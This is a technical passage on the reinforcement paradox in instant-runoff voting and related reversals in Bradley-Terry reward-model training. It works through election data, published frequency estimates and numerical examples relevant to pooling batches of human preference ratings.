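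The paradox can occur even when the third option has very few first places. In the 2023 city council election for Minneapolis's ward 7, Cashman had 3,869 first places, Graham 3,810 and Foxworth 290, or 3.6%. After Foxworth's elimination, Cashman beat Graham by 4,054 to 3,878, a margin of 176. The 185 ballots ranking Foxworth first and Cashman second were just enough for Graham to meet the runner-up conditions.

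One split that produces the paradox has a smaller part of 357 ballots: 178 of those 185, 89 that rank Cashman first and Graham second, and 90 that rank Graham first. Cashman is eliminated first there, and Graham beats Foxworth by 179 to 178. In the other 7,612 ballots, Graham beats Cashman by 3,788 to 3,787. The smaller part looks nothing like the whole ward, where Foxworth has 3.6% of first places instead of almost half. Batches of raters drawn from the same population would be very unlikely to divide this way.

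Monotonicity failure, IRV's better-known defect, occurs when raising the winner on some ballots makes it lose. It requires a closer three-way race than the reinforcement paradox does. Miller (2012) proves in *Closeness Matters* that, with three options, it can happen only if each option has between 25% and 50% of the first places. It also cannot happen when the option with the most first places beats both rivals head to head, as Cashman did.

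### A Condorcet winner is not safe

A developer might hope to rule out the paradox by checking that IRV has chosen the Condorcet winner in each batch. Felsenthal and Nurmi (2019), in *The (In)Vulnerability of 20 Voting Procedures to the Inconsistency Paradox*, show that this is not enough. In their example A is the Condorcet winner of both batches and wins both under IRV:

| Ranking | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
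|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ACB | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| BAC | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| BCA | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CAB | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| CBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In batch 1, B goes out first and A beats C by nine to seven. In batch 2, C goes out first and A beats B by seven to six. In the pooled count, A has nine first places and B and C have ten each, so A goes out first and B beats C by 15 to 14.

A is still the Condorcet winner of the pooled rankings, because if most raters in each batch prefer A to B, most raters overall do too, and the same holds for A and C. Felsenthal and Nurmi point out that any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is therefore immune to the paradox when the batches share one, but IRV does not always elect the Condorcet winner.

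## How often does the paradox occur?

Published estimates for three options run from 0.02% to about 25%, and reach 100% in one extreme model. Most of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count. McCune and Wilson take one set of rankings and ask whether it can be split in two so that an option that loses overall wins both parts. Other researchers start with two given batches and count a paradox only when the same option wins both but loses the pooled count. McCune and Wilson's figures are much higher because any set can be split in an enormous number of ways.

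The paradox's frequency depends heavily on how it is measured, even under the same assumption about opinions. If every possible distribution of rankings is equally likely, 24.9% of large sets can be split in a way that produces the paradox, but two such sets drawn separately produce it only 0.59% of the time.

### How often a suitable split exists

The 24.9% comes from a standard model called impartial anonymous culture, in which every combination of the six ranking counts is equally likely. McCune and Wilson used software to compute the exact probability from their inequalities for very large electorates, and got 191/768. The runner-up can win both parts in 22.0% of sets, the plurality loser can in 6.9%, and either can in 4.0%, depending on the split. A majority option rules the paradox out, and 9/16 of all sets have one. Of the other 7/16, 56.8% (191/336) can be split in a way that produces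 the paradox. If voters may also rank a single option, the paradox is possible in 25.3% of all sets and in 44.6% of those without a majority option.

The result depends heavily on how evenly opinion divides. McCune and Wilson varied this with a parameter, α. At α = 1 all distributions are equally likely. Lower values favour landslides, and higher values pull each of the six rankings towards a sixth of the voters. At α = 10, for example, a ranking's share has a standard deviation of about five percentage points around 16.7%. They generated 100,000 elections with 1,001 voters for each value:

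| α | A suitable split exists | No majority option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.4% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 24.7% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 98.5% |
| 30 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

Under the impartial culture model, each voter picks one of the six rankings at random. In all 100,000 elections simulated this way, the voters could be split into groups that would each elect the runner-up, and split differently into groups that would each elect the plurality loser. With 1,001 voters, each ranking gets about 167 votes, while the winner's final-round margin is typically around √1,001, or 32. Because the margin is so much smaller than the ranking counts, the conditions for the runner-up almost always hold.

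Raters may come close to this even spread when they compare three responses of nearly equal quality, because their rankings then depend mostly on chance or personal taste. But the 100% figure applies only to large panels. With 25 raters, about four give each ranking and a typical margin is about five, so the conditions will often not be met. McCune and Wilson's smallest simulated electorate had 601 voters.

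They also tried models in which opinion has more structure: candidates and voters take random positions on a line, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The positions follow a single bell curve in one version, two equal humps in another, and two unequal humps in a third, where one hump has 50% more weight than the other. The table lists the results alongside McCune and Wilson's counts for real elections.

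| Elections | A suitable split exists | Among those without a majority option |
|---|---|---|
| Line, single bell curve | 16.6% | 40.1% |
| Line, two equal humps | 16.7% | 34.1% |
| Line, two unequal humps | 11.5% | 26.5% |
| 115 real elections with three candidates | 14.8% (17) | 33.3% |
| 352 real elections, reduced to three if necessary | 24.4% (86) | 41.3% |

The version with unequal humps is the only model in which the plurality loser can win both parts more often than the runner-up can (6.5% against 5.1%). McCune and Wilson suspect this happens because the centrist, who is often eliminated first, tends to be on the slope of the larger hump in this version and gets more first-place rankings there.

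The real elections comprise 295 political contests in the United States, 30 in Scotland, and 27 votes held by the American Psychological Association. Only 115 of them started with three candidates. For the rest, McCune and Wilson ran IRV until three candidates remained, then tested the reduced election. They caution that the reduced election may permit the paradox when the original does not, or the reverse. The figure of 17 of 115 avoids this problem, while the figure of 86 of 352 comes from a larger sample. In every real election where the plurality loser could win both parts of some split, the runner-up could win both parts of another split.

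Models like these overestimate how often most voting paradoxes occur. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) notes that 6.25% of elections lack a Condorcet winner when all distributions are equally likely, but almost no real elections do. Here the same model gives 24.9%, close to the 24.4% found in the 352 elections. The close match may be partly luck, since a lower α, about 0.6, fits the 115 elections that started with three candidates better.

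McCune and Wilson also checked how much these counts depend on who voted. From each of the 352 elections, they created 10,000 artificial ones by sampling up to 1,001 of its ballots with replacement. Of the 3.52 million results, 24.2% had a suitable split. (They print 26.2%, but their separate figures for the runner-up and the plurality loser combine to 24.2%.) About half of the 86 elections that permitted the paradox also permitted it in more than 90% of their resamples. The Minneapolis ward 7 election, where the third candidate had 3.6% of first places, permitted it in only 34%. Of the 208 elections without a majority option, 187 permitted the paradox in at least one resample.

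A resample is like hiring a new group of raters from the same population, so the study suggests that permitting the paradox is often a stable feature of a population's opinions. It does not estimate how often two groups from that population would show a reversal.

### How often two batches show it

The lowest estimate comes from *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2014), a study of 14 voting rules. In its model, the candidates are three points on a plane, voters are spread around a centre in a bell-shaped distribution, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Plassmann and Tideman set the parameters so that the simulated results varied in the same way as real ranking data. For each electorate size, they drew a million pairs of elections, equal in size or one voter apart, and merged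 each pair.

| Rankings in the two batches together | Pairs showing the paradox under IRV |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37% |
| 20 | 0.32% |
| 50 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

Odd totals, such as 11 and 21, give nearly the same rates. The percentages are shares of all pairs, including pairs that cannot show the paradox because their two winners differ.

In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Optimal Voting Rules for Few Candidates*, Heilmaier (2020) argues that the rate should be calculated among pairs of districts with the same winner rather than among all pairs. Heilmaier considers two large districts, with all distributions equally likely, under plurality with runoff. In this rule the two options with the most first places go to a final round, so with three options it always elects the IRV winner. The paradox occurs in 0.59% of all pairs, but in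 1.77% of the third of pairs that have the same winner in both districts. The higher rate is the relevant one for a developer who has just seen response A win two batches. If the winners in Plassmann and Tideman's pairs also matched a third of the time, their rates would triple to about 1.1% for ten rankings and 0.06% for large electorates.

Differences in how often IRV elects a Condorcet winner help explain the remaining thirtyfold gap between 0.59% and 0.02%. A reversal can happen only if, in at least one of the two batches or the pooled count, there is no Condorcet winner or IRV passes over one. In Plassmann and Tideman's large elections, IRV passes over a Condorcet winner about 0.3% of the time, and another 0.09% of elections have none. When all distributions are equally likely, 6.25% of elections have none, and Heilmaier cites a figure of 4% for how often the runoff rule misses one that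 exists. Together that makes about 10%, some 25 times the share in Plassmann and Tideman's elections.

Courtin, Mbih and colleagues (2010), in *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules*, studied the family of rules that eliminate options by points, including IRV. They also generally drew two sets of rankings and merged them, using both the model with equally likely distributions and the one in which voters choose rankings at random. McCune and Wilson describe the paper's rates as similarly small and quote its conclusion about the paradox that "one should not be unduly worried about its theoretical possibility". They do not dispute the numbers, and say that they would find similarly low rates if they split each real election at random, but that their own rates are high because they choose the split.

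They argue that it is reasonable to ask whether a split exists, because a losing candidate who can point to two groups and claim victory in both has some reason to feel wronged. For training data, which of the two kinds of estimate to use depends on how the batches were formed.

### Three ways to form batches

Suppose a developer recruits one pool of raters and randomly splits it into two batches. Nobody has measured how often the paradox occurs under such a split, either for real ballots or for ratings of model responses. McCune and Wilson expect the rate to be low. This is an informed guess, but the arithmetic supports it for large electorates.

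In Alaska's Senate District E, splits that produce the paradox exist for both losing candidates, but random assignment would, for practical purposes, never produce one. Roger Holland, for example, would have to beat Cathy Giessel head to head in at least one half. He trailed her by 1,930 votes in the final round, so he would trail by about 965 on average in a random half. The standard deviation of that margin is about 59 votes (half the square root of the 13,836 ballots still in the count), so chance would have to shift it by more than 16 standard deviations for him to beat her.

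The risk is greater when there are few raters and their first choices are almost evenly divided. In the earlier example, A won both batches of 13 drawn from 26 rankings, of which eight were ABC, nine BAC and nine CAB. There are 10,400,600 ways to choose which 13 raters go into batch 1. A wins both batches without a tie only if each has four ABC rankings and the BAC and CAB rankings divide six to three in one batch and three to six in the other. That happens in 987,840 of the choices, or 9.5%. The example was constructed to show the paradox, so this figure does not estimate the rate for an ordinary prompt. But it shows that assigning raters at random does not guarantee avoiding the paradox when first-place counts are as close as eight, nine and nine.

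Adding raters usually makes the paradox less likely. When the population prefers one option, that option's lead grows in proportion to the number of raters, while chance differences between the halves grow only with its square root. When opinion is spread exactly evenly, both the lead and the chance differences grow with the square root, so beyond a certain point more raters do not make the paradox less likely. Of the published designs, Courtin and colleagues' simulations with randomly chosen rankings match this case best, since two batches of independent random rankings are equivalent to one pool split at random.

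**Pools that differ systematically.** Two vendors may recruit people with different training or tastes. Heilmaier's 1.77% is somewhat relevant, but Heilmaier assumes that the two districts' opinions are unrelated. Plassmann and Tideman also seem to have drawn separate elections rather than two samples of one electorate. They warn that the merged rankings might not be distributed like rankings from a real election, and their rate stops falling at 0.02%, whereas it should keep falling towards zero for two samples of one electorate.

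Real rater pools probably lie in between. They will agree on many prompts, perhaps because one response is plainly wrong, and differ in a consistent direction on others. The risk comes from differences like the one in the 26-ranking example, where A is an acceptable compromise in both pools but the first pool favours B over C and the second favours C over B. For instance, one pool might like short answers and the other long ones, with A of medium length. Adding raters in the same proportions does not remove the paradox. With 1,300 raters in each pool instead of 13, A would still win both pools and lose the pooled count.

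How often rater pools differ in this way is unknown. Finding out would require two pools to rank the same three or more responses to the same prompts, but the two vendors behind HelpSteer3-Preference never judged the same prompts.

McCune and Wilson's figures apply directly when someone chooses the split after seeing the rankings. Someone who can assign each rater to either group, and wants to show that a losing response "won in both groups", could succeed in roughly a quarter of large three-option sets if those sets resemble the 352 elections, and in nearly all of them if opinion is close to evenly spread.

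Few people have that much freedom, because a credible split has to follow a label such as vendor, language, week or region. The figures are therefore upper limits. But ten weekly batches can still form two groups in 511 ways, and an analyst who tries them all is more likely to find a reversal than one who fixed the groups in advance. No published estimate covers such limited searches. McCune and Wilson list splits into parts of roughly equal size as future work, and expect them to produce the paradox less often.

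### Small panels and ties

Nearly all these estimates concern hundreds or thousands of voters. A panel that ranks responses to one prompt may have 5 or 20 members, and ties begin to matter at that size.

With three options and complete rankings, the paradox needs at least 13 raters unless a tie-break decides at least one of the counts. This follows from the conditions for the runner-up. A's final-round margin over B is at least one, so at least three raters must rank CAB. A and B each need more first places than C. If C has exactly three, the margin can only be one, so B must have two more first places than A. The smallest such set has four first places for A, six for B and three for C. If C has four or more, the total is at least 14. For the plurality loser to win both parts, the minimum is 26 raters.

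Batch 1 of the 26-ranking example, with four ABC, six BAC and three CAB rankings, has the minimum size. A wins the whole batch by seven to six, but the batch can be split into two parts that B wins. In the part with two ABC, three BAC and three CAB, A is eliminated first and B beats C by five to three. In the other part, with two ABC and three BAC, B beats A by three to two.

Every reversal Plassmann and Tideman counted for totals of ten and 11 rankings therefore involved a tie-break. They deliberately included such cases, using a random order to break ties, because real elections have ties too. In their simulations, 21% of IRV elections with ten voters ended in a tie, but only about 1% of those with 11 did. The last two options cannot tie when the number of complete rankings is odd. With 20 and 21 voters, the rates were 11.5% and 1.2%.

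pref-voting, a software library for comparing voting rules, includes an example with just seven rankings. With the options renamed, it is as follows:

| Ranking | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| CAB | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A fixed list breaks every tie by eliminating B before C and C before A. In batch 1, each option has one first place, so B is eliminated and A beats C by two to one. In batch 2, B has two first places and A and C have one each. C is eliminated, which leaves A and B tied at two each, so B is eliminated and A wins again. When the batches are pooled, B has three first places and A and C have two each, so C is eliminated and B beats A by four to three.

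B would win the pooled count however the tie between A and C was broken, since it also beats C by four to three if A is eliminated. But A's two wins depend on the list. If the developer drew lots for each tie, A would win batch 1 with probability 1/3 and batch 2 with probability 1/4, so it would win both with probability 1/12. The list preserves the guarantee about matching elimination orders, but that guarantee does not apply here because B is eliminated before C in batch 1 and after C in batch 2.

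Larger panels also have this problem. When the 26 raters in the earlier example are split at random into two batches of 13, A ties for the fewest first places in both batches in a further 21.4% of possible splits. If ties are broken by lot, A survives in both batches in a quarter of these cases, which raises the overall chance of the paradox from 9.5% to 14.8%. A fixed tie-breaking list that always keeps A raises the chance to 30.9%, and one that always removes A leaves it at 9.5%.

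A developer can avoid most final-round ties by using an odd number of raters. But if an odd panel, such as one with 21 raters, is later split in two, one of the batches will have an even number.

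## Do the three-option results hold for two options or for longer lists?

The reinforcement paradox cannot occur with two options. It can occur with four or more, but either a majority option or matching elimination orders still prevents it. The exact inequalities and published rates apply only to three options.

### Two options

With two options, IRV is simply majority rule. Suppose A wins two batches of *n*₁ and *n*₂ rankings, with *a*₁ and *a*₂ first places. Then

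*a*₁ > *n*₁/2 and *a*₂ > *n*₂/2, so *a*₁ + *a*₂ > (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/2.

With two options, if A wins every batch, it has more than half of the pooled first places, however many batches there are and however unequal their sizes. A developer who merges several raters' choices between two responses into one label therefore cannot run into the IRV paradox on that label. This does not settle whether a reward model fitted to many such labels can show a similar reversal.

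The proof requires A to win every batch, not just most of them. Suppose three batches have seven raters each. B wins the first two 4 to 3, and A wins the third 7 to 0. A wins the pooled count 13 to 8. So even with two options, a developer should add up the raters' choices rather than take a majority vote among the batch winners.

### Turning a short list into a long one

Any three-option example becomes a four-option example if every rater puts a new response, D, last. D has no first places, so it drops out first in each batch and in the pooled count, leaving the original rankings. In the 26-ranking example, A still wins both batches of 13 and B still wins the pooled count. Adding six responses below the original three gives a list of nine, the longest that InstructGPT's raters ranked. The six tie at zero first places, but any tie-breaking method removes them all before A, B or C.

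The extra responses can also be near-copies of the original three. Voting theorists call a set of options clones if every rater ranks them next to each other, in any order. Boehmer and colleagues compare ten ways of combining rankings and list IRV as the only one that is independent of clones, which means that replacing a set of clones with a single option does not affect which set or option wins. If nine responses form three sets of clones, IRV picks the same set as it would if each set were one response. The three-option inequalities then give the exact conditions for a set that loses overall to win both parts of a split. Real raters would seldom rank all the members of each set next to each other.

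### What still protects a developer

Neither safeguard depends on the number of options, and both extend to any number of batches. A response with more than half of all first places must have a majority in at least one batch. If all the batches have the same elimination order, the pooled count has that order too, because the first-place inequalities add up across batches.

The three-option inequalities can also apply to longer lists when batches agree only on the early eliminations. If two batches put the same option last in a round, the pooled count does too, a property Boehmer and colleagues call "reinforcement at the bottom." So if every batch eliminates the same six of nine responses in the same order, the pooled count eliminates them in that order as well, and the inequalities apply to the remaining three.

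The order of those six can differ between batches if the six have little support. Suppose that in every batch the six together have fewer first places than each of the other three. Even if one of the six received the first places of the other five, it would still trail the leading three, so all six drop out first. The inequality still holds when the batches are added, so the six also drop out first in the pooled count.

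With three options, two batches that have the same winner and the same runner-up must have the same elimination order. With four, they need not, and the paradox can occur:

| Ranking | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| BACD | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| CABD | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| DABC | 6 | 3 | 9 |

In batch 1, C drops out first and D second. In batch 2, D drops out first and C second. A then beats B by 13 to 7 in both batches. But when the batches are pooled, A has eight first places, fewer than any rival, so it drops out first. Its rankings pass to B, which wins with 22 of the 40, even though 26 raters prefer A to B. A developer with long lists therefore needs to compare complete elimination orders, not just the final two responses.

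### What changes with four or more options

In this example A wins both batches with 20% of the first places, below the 25% minimum for three options. The minimum is lower with more options because the winner can collect transfers in more rounds. If the winner starts with *x* first places, the first option to drop out has fewer than *x*, so the winner then has fewer than 2*x*. The second to drop out has fewer than 2*x*, so the winner then has fewer than 4*x*, and so on. With *m* options, an IRV winner must start with more than 1/2^(*m* − 1) of the first places, which is a quarter for three options, an eighth for four and 1/256 for nine. An option that wins both parts of a split must exceed this share, though it may need more to produce a paradox.

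The 13-rater minimum also fails. Here 11 raters rank five responses:

| Ranking | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| BACDE | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| CBADE | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DBACE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EBACD | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In batch 1, B has no first places and drops out immediately. D and E follow, in either order, and A beats C by four to two. A wins batch 2 by three to two. In the pooled count, B has two first places and stays in while D, E and then C drop out. The four rankings that put those options first all pass to B, which beats A by six to five.

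The batch 1 result is the doubtful one because four of the six raters in that batch preferred B to A. With longer lists, raters can split their first-place votes among more responses, so a response that nearly everyone ranks second may get no first-place votes.

Other paradoxes also need fewer voters when there are more options. Brandt, Matthäus and Saile (2022), in *Minimal voting paradoxes*, used a computer to search for the smallest examples of nine paradoxes, with up to ten options and 20 voters. With three options, it takes at least seven voters for the first-place count to elect an option that loses every head-to-head comparison, but with four options it takes only five. The search doesn't show how often the paradoxes occur.

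An exact test for four options would involve 24 ranking counts instead of six, and many more pairs of elimination orders. McCune and Wilson leave it to future work. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they apply the three-option test to 416 real elections, after reducing 284 of them to three candidates.

The reduction can miss a paradox. In the 40-ranking example above, A drops out first, so the reduced election contains only B, C and D. B has a majority there, and the test rules out a paradox even though A won both batches.

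Reducing the list to three candidates can also create a paradox. Five candidates ran in the 2021 city council election for Minneapolis's ward 2, and Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab in the final round. McCune and Wilson describe two ways to divide the ward's 11 precincts so that Arab wins both parts when only the last three candidates are counted. When all five are counted, Arab wins both parts in only one of these divisions.

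The paradox can also occur with many more than three options. In a 2021 commissioner election in Portland, Maine, with 11 candidates, Marpheen Chann beat Nasreen Sheikh-Yousef by 3,695 to 3,520 in the final round. Sheikh-Yousef would have won among the absentee voters and three precincts combined, and also among the remaining voters. McCune and Wilson checked their divisions of the Portland voters with all the candidates included and report no case where the paradox disappears.

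### Does a longer list make the paradox more common?

When two batches have the same winner, the losers can drop out in two orders with three options, six with four and 40,320 with nine. If all these orders were equally likely, the two batches would match half the time with three options, but only one time in 40,320 with nine. Real raters agree more than that, but a developer who compares complete orders will still find fewer matches on long lists. Majority options will probably be rarer too, because first places are split among more responses.

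None of this proves that the paradox is more common. Many differences in elimination order will involve only weak responses that never affect the winner. Two batches must also choose the same winner for a paradox to occur, and they may do so less often when more responses have a chance of winning. That would lower the rate among all pairs of batches, but not necessarily among pairs that agree on the winner.

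Measuring how often the paradox occurs with four or more options could settle the matter, but no one seems to have done so. McCune and Wilson know of only two earlier attempts to measure its frequency under IRV, by Plassmann and Tideman and by Courtin and colleagues, and both focus on three options. Boehmer and colleagues simulate ten options, but they compare the rankings that different rules produce and do not merge batches.

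### More than two batches

A response can win every batch, however many there are, and still lose the pooled count. With five copies of each of the two 13-ranking batches from the earlier example, A wins all ten batches. But the pooled count has 40 ABC, 45 BAC and 45 CAB rankings, so A drops out first, and B beats C by 85 to 45.

If A wins every batch but loses when all of them are merged, a developer who adds the batches one at a time must reach a first batch that makes A lose. A wins the earlier batches combined and also wins that batch alone, so merging the two produces a two-batch paradox. A rule that avoids the paradox with two batches therefore avoids it with any number.

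Under IRV, the winner can change more than once as batches merge. McCune and Wilson give an example with 530 rankings of three options, which divide into four batches:

| Rankings counted | Number | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 85 | A |
| Batch 2 | 122 | A |
| Batch 3 | 109 | C |
| Batch 4 | 214 | C |
| Batches 1 and 2 | 207 | B |
| Batches 3 and 4 | 323 | B |
| All four | 530 | A |

B wins none of the four batches, wins both merged pairs, and loses to A when all four batches are combined. If the batches were weekly deliveries, a developer would get different results from the same rankings by counting them weekly, fortnightly or monthly.

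Precincts are the closest parallel in election data to a developer's batches, because their boundaries exist before anyone sees the ballots. McCune and Wilson searched for ways to group whole precincts into two parts so that a candidate who loses the full election wins both. They found such a grouping in nine of 304 elections (3.0%). When they used larger districts instead of precincts, they found one in only a single election out of 84 (1.2%). When they could assign each ballot to either part, 103 of the 416 elections (24.8%) permitted the paradox.

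These searches considered every possible grouping, so the rate for a single grouping fixed in advance should be lower. They also used elections reduced to three candidates. No one has measured how often a candidate wins each of several equal batches but loses the pooled count, and McCune and Wilson suggest larger numbers of batches for future work.

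## Can ordinary reward-model training show the same reversal?

Ordinary reward-model training can show the same reversal, but for a different reason. Most preference training fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pooled comparisons rather than holding a vote. Response A can get the highest score when the model is fitted to either of two batches alone, but lose first place when it is fitted to both together. This can happen when the batches divide their comparisons unevenly among the pairs of responses. The reversal is impossible if raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score.

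### A loss that adds up

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the Bradley-Terry loss as a sum over pairs of responses:

*L*(*r*) = Σ *n*(X ≻ Y) · ln(1 + *e*^(*r*(Y) − *r*(X)))

Here *r*(X) is the score of response X, and *n*(X ≻ Y) is the number of comparisons in which a rater preferred X to Y. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the preferred response scores much higher than the other, and roughly the difference between their scores if it scores much lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

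When a developer merges two batches, the counts add, and so do the losses: *L*₁₊₂(*r*) = *L*₁(*r*) + *L*₂(*r*). If the same reward function minimizes the loss on both batches, it also minimizes the total, and any other function with the same total must also minimize the loss on both. The best functions for the pool are therefore exactly those that are best for both batches, which is the full reinforcement condition that IRV can break when rounds are tied. The argument works for any loss that sums over comparisons and any type of reward model, provided that training finds the minimum. It is the maximum-likelihood lemma in logarithms, because the loss is the negative log-probability of the data.

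This guarantee applies only when both batches produce the same reward function, and two batches of real comparisons will almost never produce exactly the same scores. If the batches agree only that A comes first, additivity does not guarantee that A comes first in the pool. Even if they agree on the complete order, the pooled order can differ, whereas two batches with the same IRV elimination order always produce that order when pooled.

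### When every pair gets equal attention

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count if raters compare all pairs equally often. The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where a small change in A's score makes no difference. With *k* comparisons of each pair, this means that

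Σ *k* · σ(*r*(A) − *r*(Y)) = the number of comparisons that A won,

where the sum runs over A's rivals Y and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the predicted chance of winning with a lead of *x*. The fitted scores thus predict exactly as many wins for each response as it had. If A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every third response, and a better than even chance against B itself. It predicts more wins for A, so A must have had more. The order of the scores is the order of the win totals.

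Win totals add across batches. If A won more comparisons than B in each batch, it won more in the pool, so reinforcement holds for the top response and the ranking of every other pair. The batches can differ in size, as long as each one compares all its pairs equally often.

Complete rankings satisfy this condition because each one gives exactly one comparison per pair. In the 26-ranking example, A wins 17 comparisons in batch 1, B wins 16 and C wins 6. In batch 2, A wins 17, B wins 10 and C wins 12. A also leads the pooled Borda scores, which are the sums of these totals. A reward model therefore ranks A first in each batch and in the pooled data, unlike IRV.

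Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data from randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any score. The same algebra works for a finite dataset with exactly equal counts for every pair, but random sampling makes the counts only roughly equal, which could change a close result. A response that wins all its comparisons also has no finite best score, because raising its score always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite and preserves the Borda order.

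The result also depends on the logistic curve σ. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) studies a stricter form of reinforcement called separability, which requires that if A scores above B in two datasets, it also does so in the merged one, even when neither comes first. The paper tests this on the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution's curve instead of σ. With three options and equal numbers of comparisons, about 1.5% of randomly drawn pairs of datasets violated separability, and the share rose with more options. The rate for Bradley-Terry on such data is zero, by the argument above.

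### When the comparisons are uneven

Suppose raters compare A with C and B with C, but nobody compares A with B. The two batches divide their effort differently:

| | A preferred to C | B preferred to C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | A, B, C |
| Batch 2 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | A, B, C |
| Pooled | 79 of 120 (66%) | 101 of 120 (84%) | B, A, C |

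Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if raters compare a response with only one rival, the fitted score gap between the two reproduces the observed win rate exactly. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap is the natural log of the ratio of wins to losses. With C's score set to zero, A scores ln 19 = 2.94 and B scores ln 9 = 2.20 in batch 1. In batch 2, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.20. In the pooled data, A scores 0.66 and B scores 1.67.

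The winner changes when the batches are pooled, even though both batches rank the responses in the same order and no comparison changes its label. Raters in batch 1 liked A and B much better than C, while raters in batch 2 only slightly preferred them. Most of B's comparisons come from batch 1 and most of A's from batch 2, so the pooled rates partly reflect which group judged which response. This is an ordinary case of Simpson's paradox. If each batch had 60 comparisons of each pair at the same rates, A would win 93 of 120 and B 87 of 120, so A would still rank first.

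A few direct comparisons between A and B would not prevent the reversal. If each batch also had ten of them and A won six, A would still lead in both batches and B would still lead in the pool. To keep first place, A would need at least 23 more direct wins than losses. At a 60% win rate, that takes more than 110 direct comparisons, almost as many as either response has against C.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that separability fails for a broad class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. In their example, raters prefer A to C by six to four in both datasets. C also beats B by 100 to 1 in the first dataset, and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. A model fitted to either dataset alone ranks A above C, but a model fitted to the merged data ranks C first, B second and A last. They call this "perfectly sensible" because the merged data overwhelmingly favour C over B and B over A, but only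 slightly favour A over C.

That defence does not apply to the table above, where no strong chain of evidence favours B over A. The two groups of raters agree on the order, and B wins in the pooled data only because of how the comparisons were distributed. Pooling also reverses a winner that both groups share, whereas the two datasets in Noothigattu and colleagues' example have different winners.

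### A definition of consistency for reward models

Dai and Fleisig have proposed a version of reinforcement for reward models. A training method is consistent if, whenever a response A outscores another response by more than a margin ε in the model trained on "any sufficiently-large subset of voters", it also does so in the model trained on all the voters. The definition covers responses that no rater has seen, and the margin lets a developer ignore trivial differences in score. In the table above, A leads B by 0.20 in batch 2, so the reversal would not count as a violation if ε were 0.21 or more.

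Dai and Fleisig do not specify how large a subset must be, and the choice matters a great deal. The full set of voters is a subset of itself, and surely a large enough one. Read literally, the condition therefore includes among its premises what it is supposed to guarantee, so every training method satisfies it.

Excluding the full group does not help much, because if one rater is removed from the pooled data in the table, the remaining raters still put B first. A therefore does not outscore B in every large subset, so the definition does not count the reversal as a failure. To detect the reversal, a developer would have to name the groups that matter, such as two vendors' raters, and require the pooled result to match whatever those groups agree on.

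The definition also refers only to voters, not to the comparisons they made. Dai and Fleisig note elsewhere in the paper that RLHF does not guarantee which raters judge which responses. The reversal here comes from how raters are matched to responses, so a useful definition would need to mention that matching.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

When several people judge the same pair, a developer can replace their judgements with a single majority label before training. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. This follows from the Borda argument, because with one label for each pair, the comparisons are balanced and a response's win total is the number of majorities it won.

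Training on majority labels can change which option wins. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of judgements favour A over B, 60% favour A over C, and 90% favour B over C. An ordinary reward model ranks B first because of its large lead over C. A model trained on majority labels ranks A first because A beats both B and C. Xiao and colleagues point out that usually at most one person labels each comparison, in which case majority labelling and standard training are the same.

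They examine whether reward models respect unanimous preferences, majority options, majority rankings and Condorcet winners, but they do not examine reinforcement. Whether reinforcement holds depends on when the developer takes the majority. If the developer takes it within each of two batches and trains on all the resulting labels, every pair has two labels, the win totals add, and reinforcement holds. If the developer merges the raters first and then takes a new majority for each pair, reinforcement can fail.

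With three responses, even the second method cannot show the reversal. A sole Copeland winner among three never loses a head-to-head majority, so a response that wins both batches also wins the pool. With five responses, a response can lose one head-to-head majority and still be the sole winner. In the example below, five raters in each batch judge every pair, and each entry gives the votes for the first and second response.

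| Pair | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0–5 | 3–2 | 3–7 |
| A–C | 3–2 | 0–5 | 3–7 |
| A–D | 3–2 | 3–2 | 6–4 |
| A–E | 3–2 | 3–2 | 6–4 |
| B–C | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4–6 |
| B–D | 3–2 | 3–2 | 6–4 |
| B–E | 2–3 | 5–0 | 7–3 |
| C–D | 3–2 | 0–5 | 3–7 |
| C–E | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4–6 |
| D–E | 3–2 | 3–2 | 6–4 |

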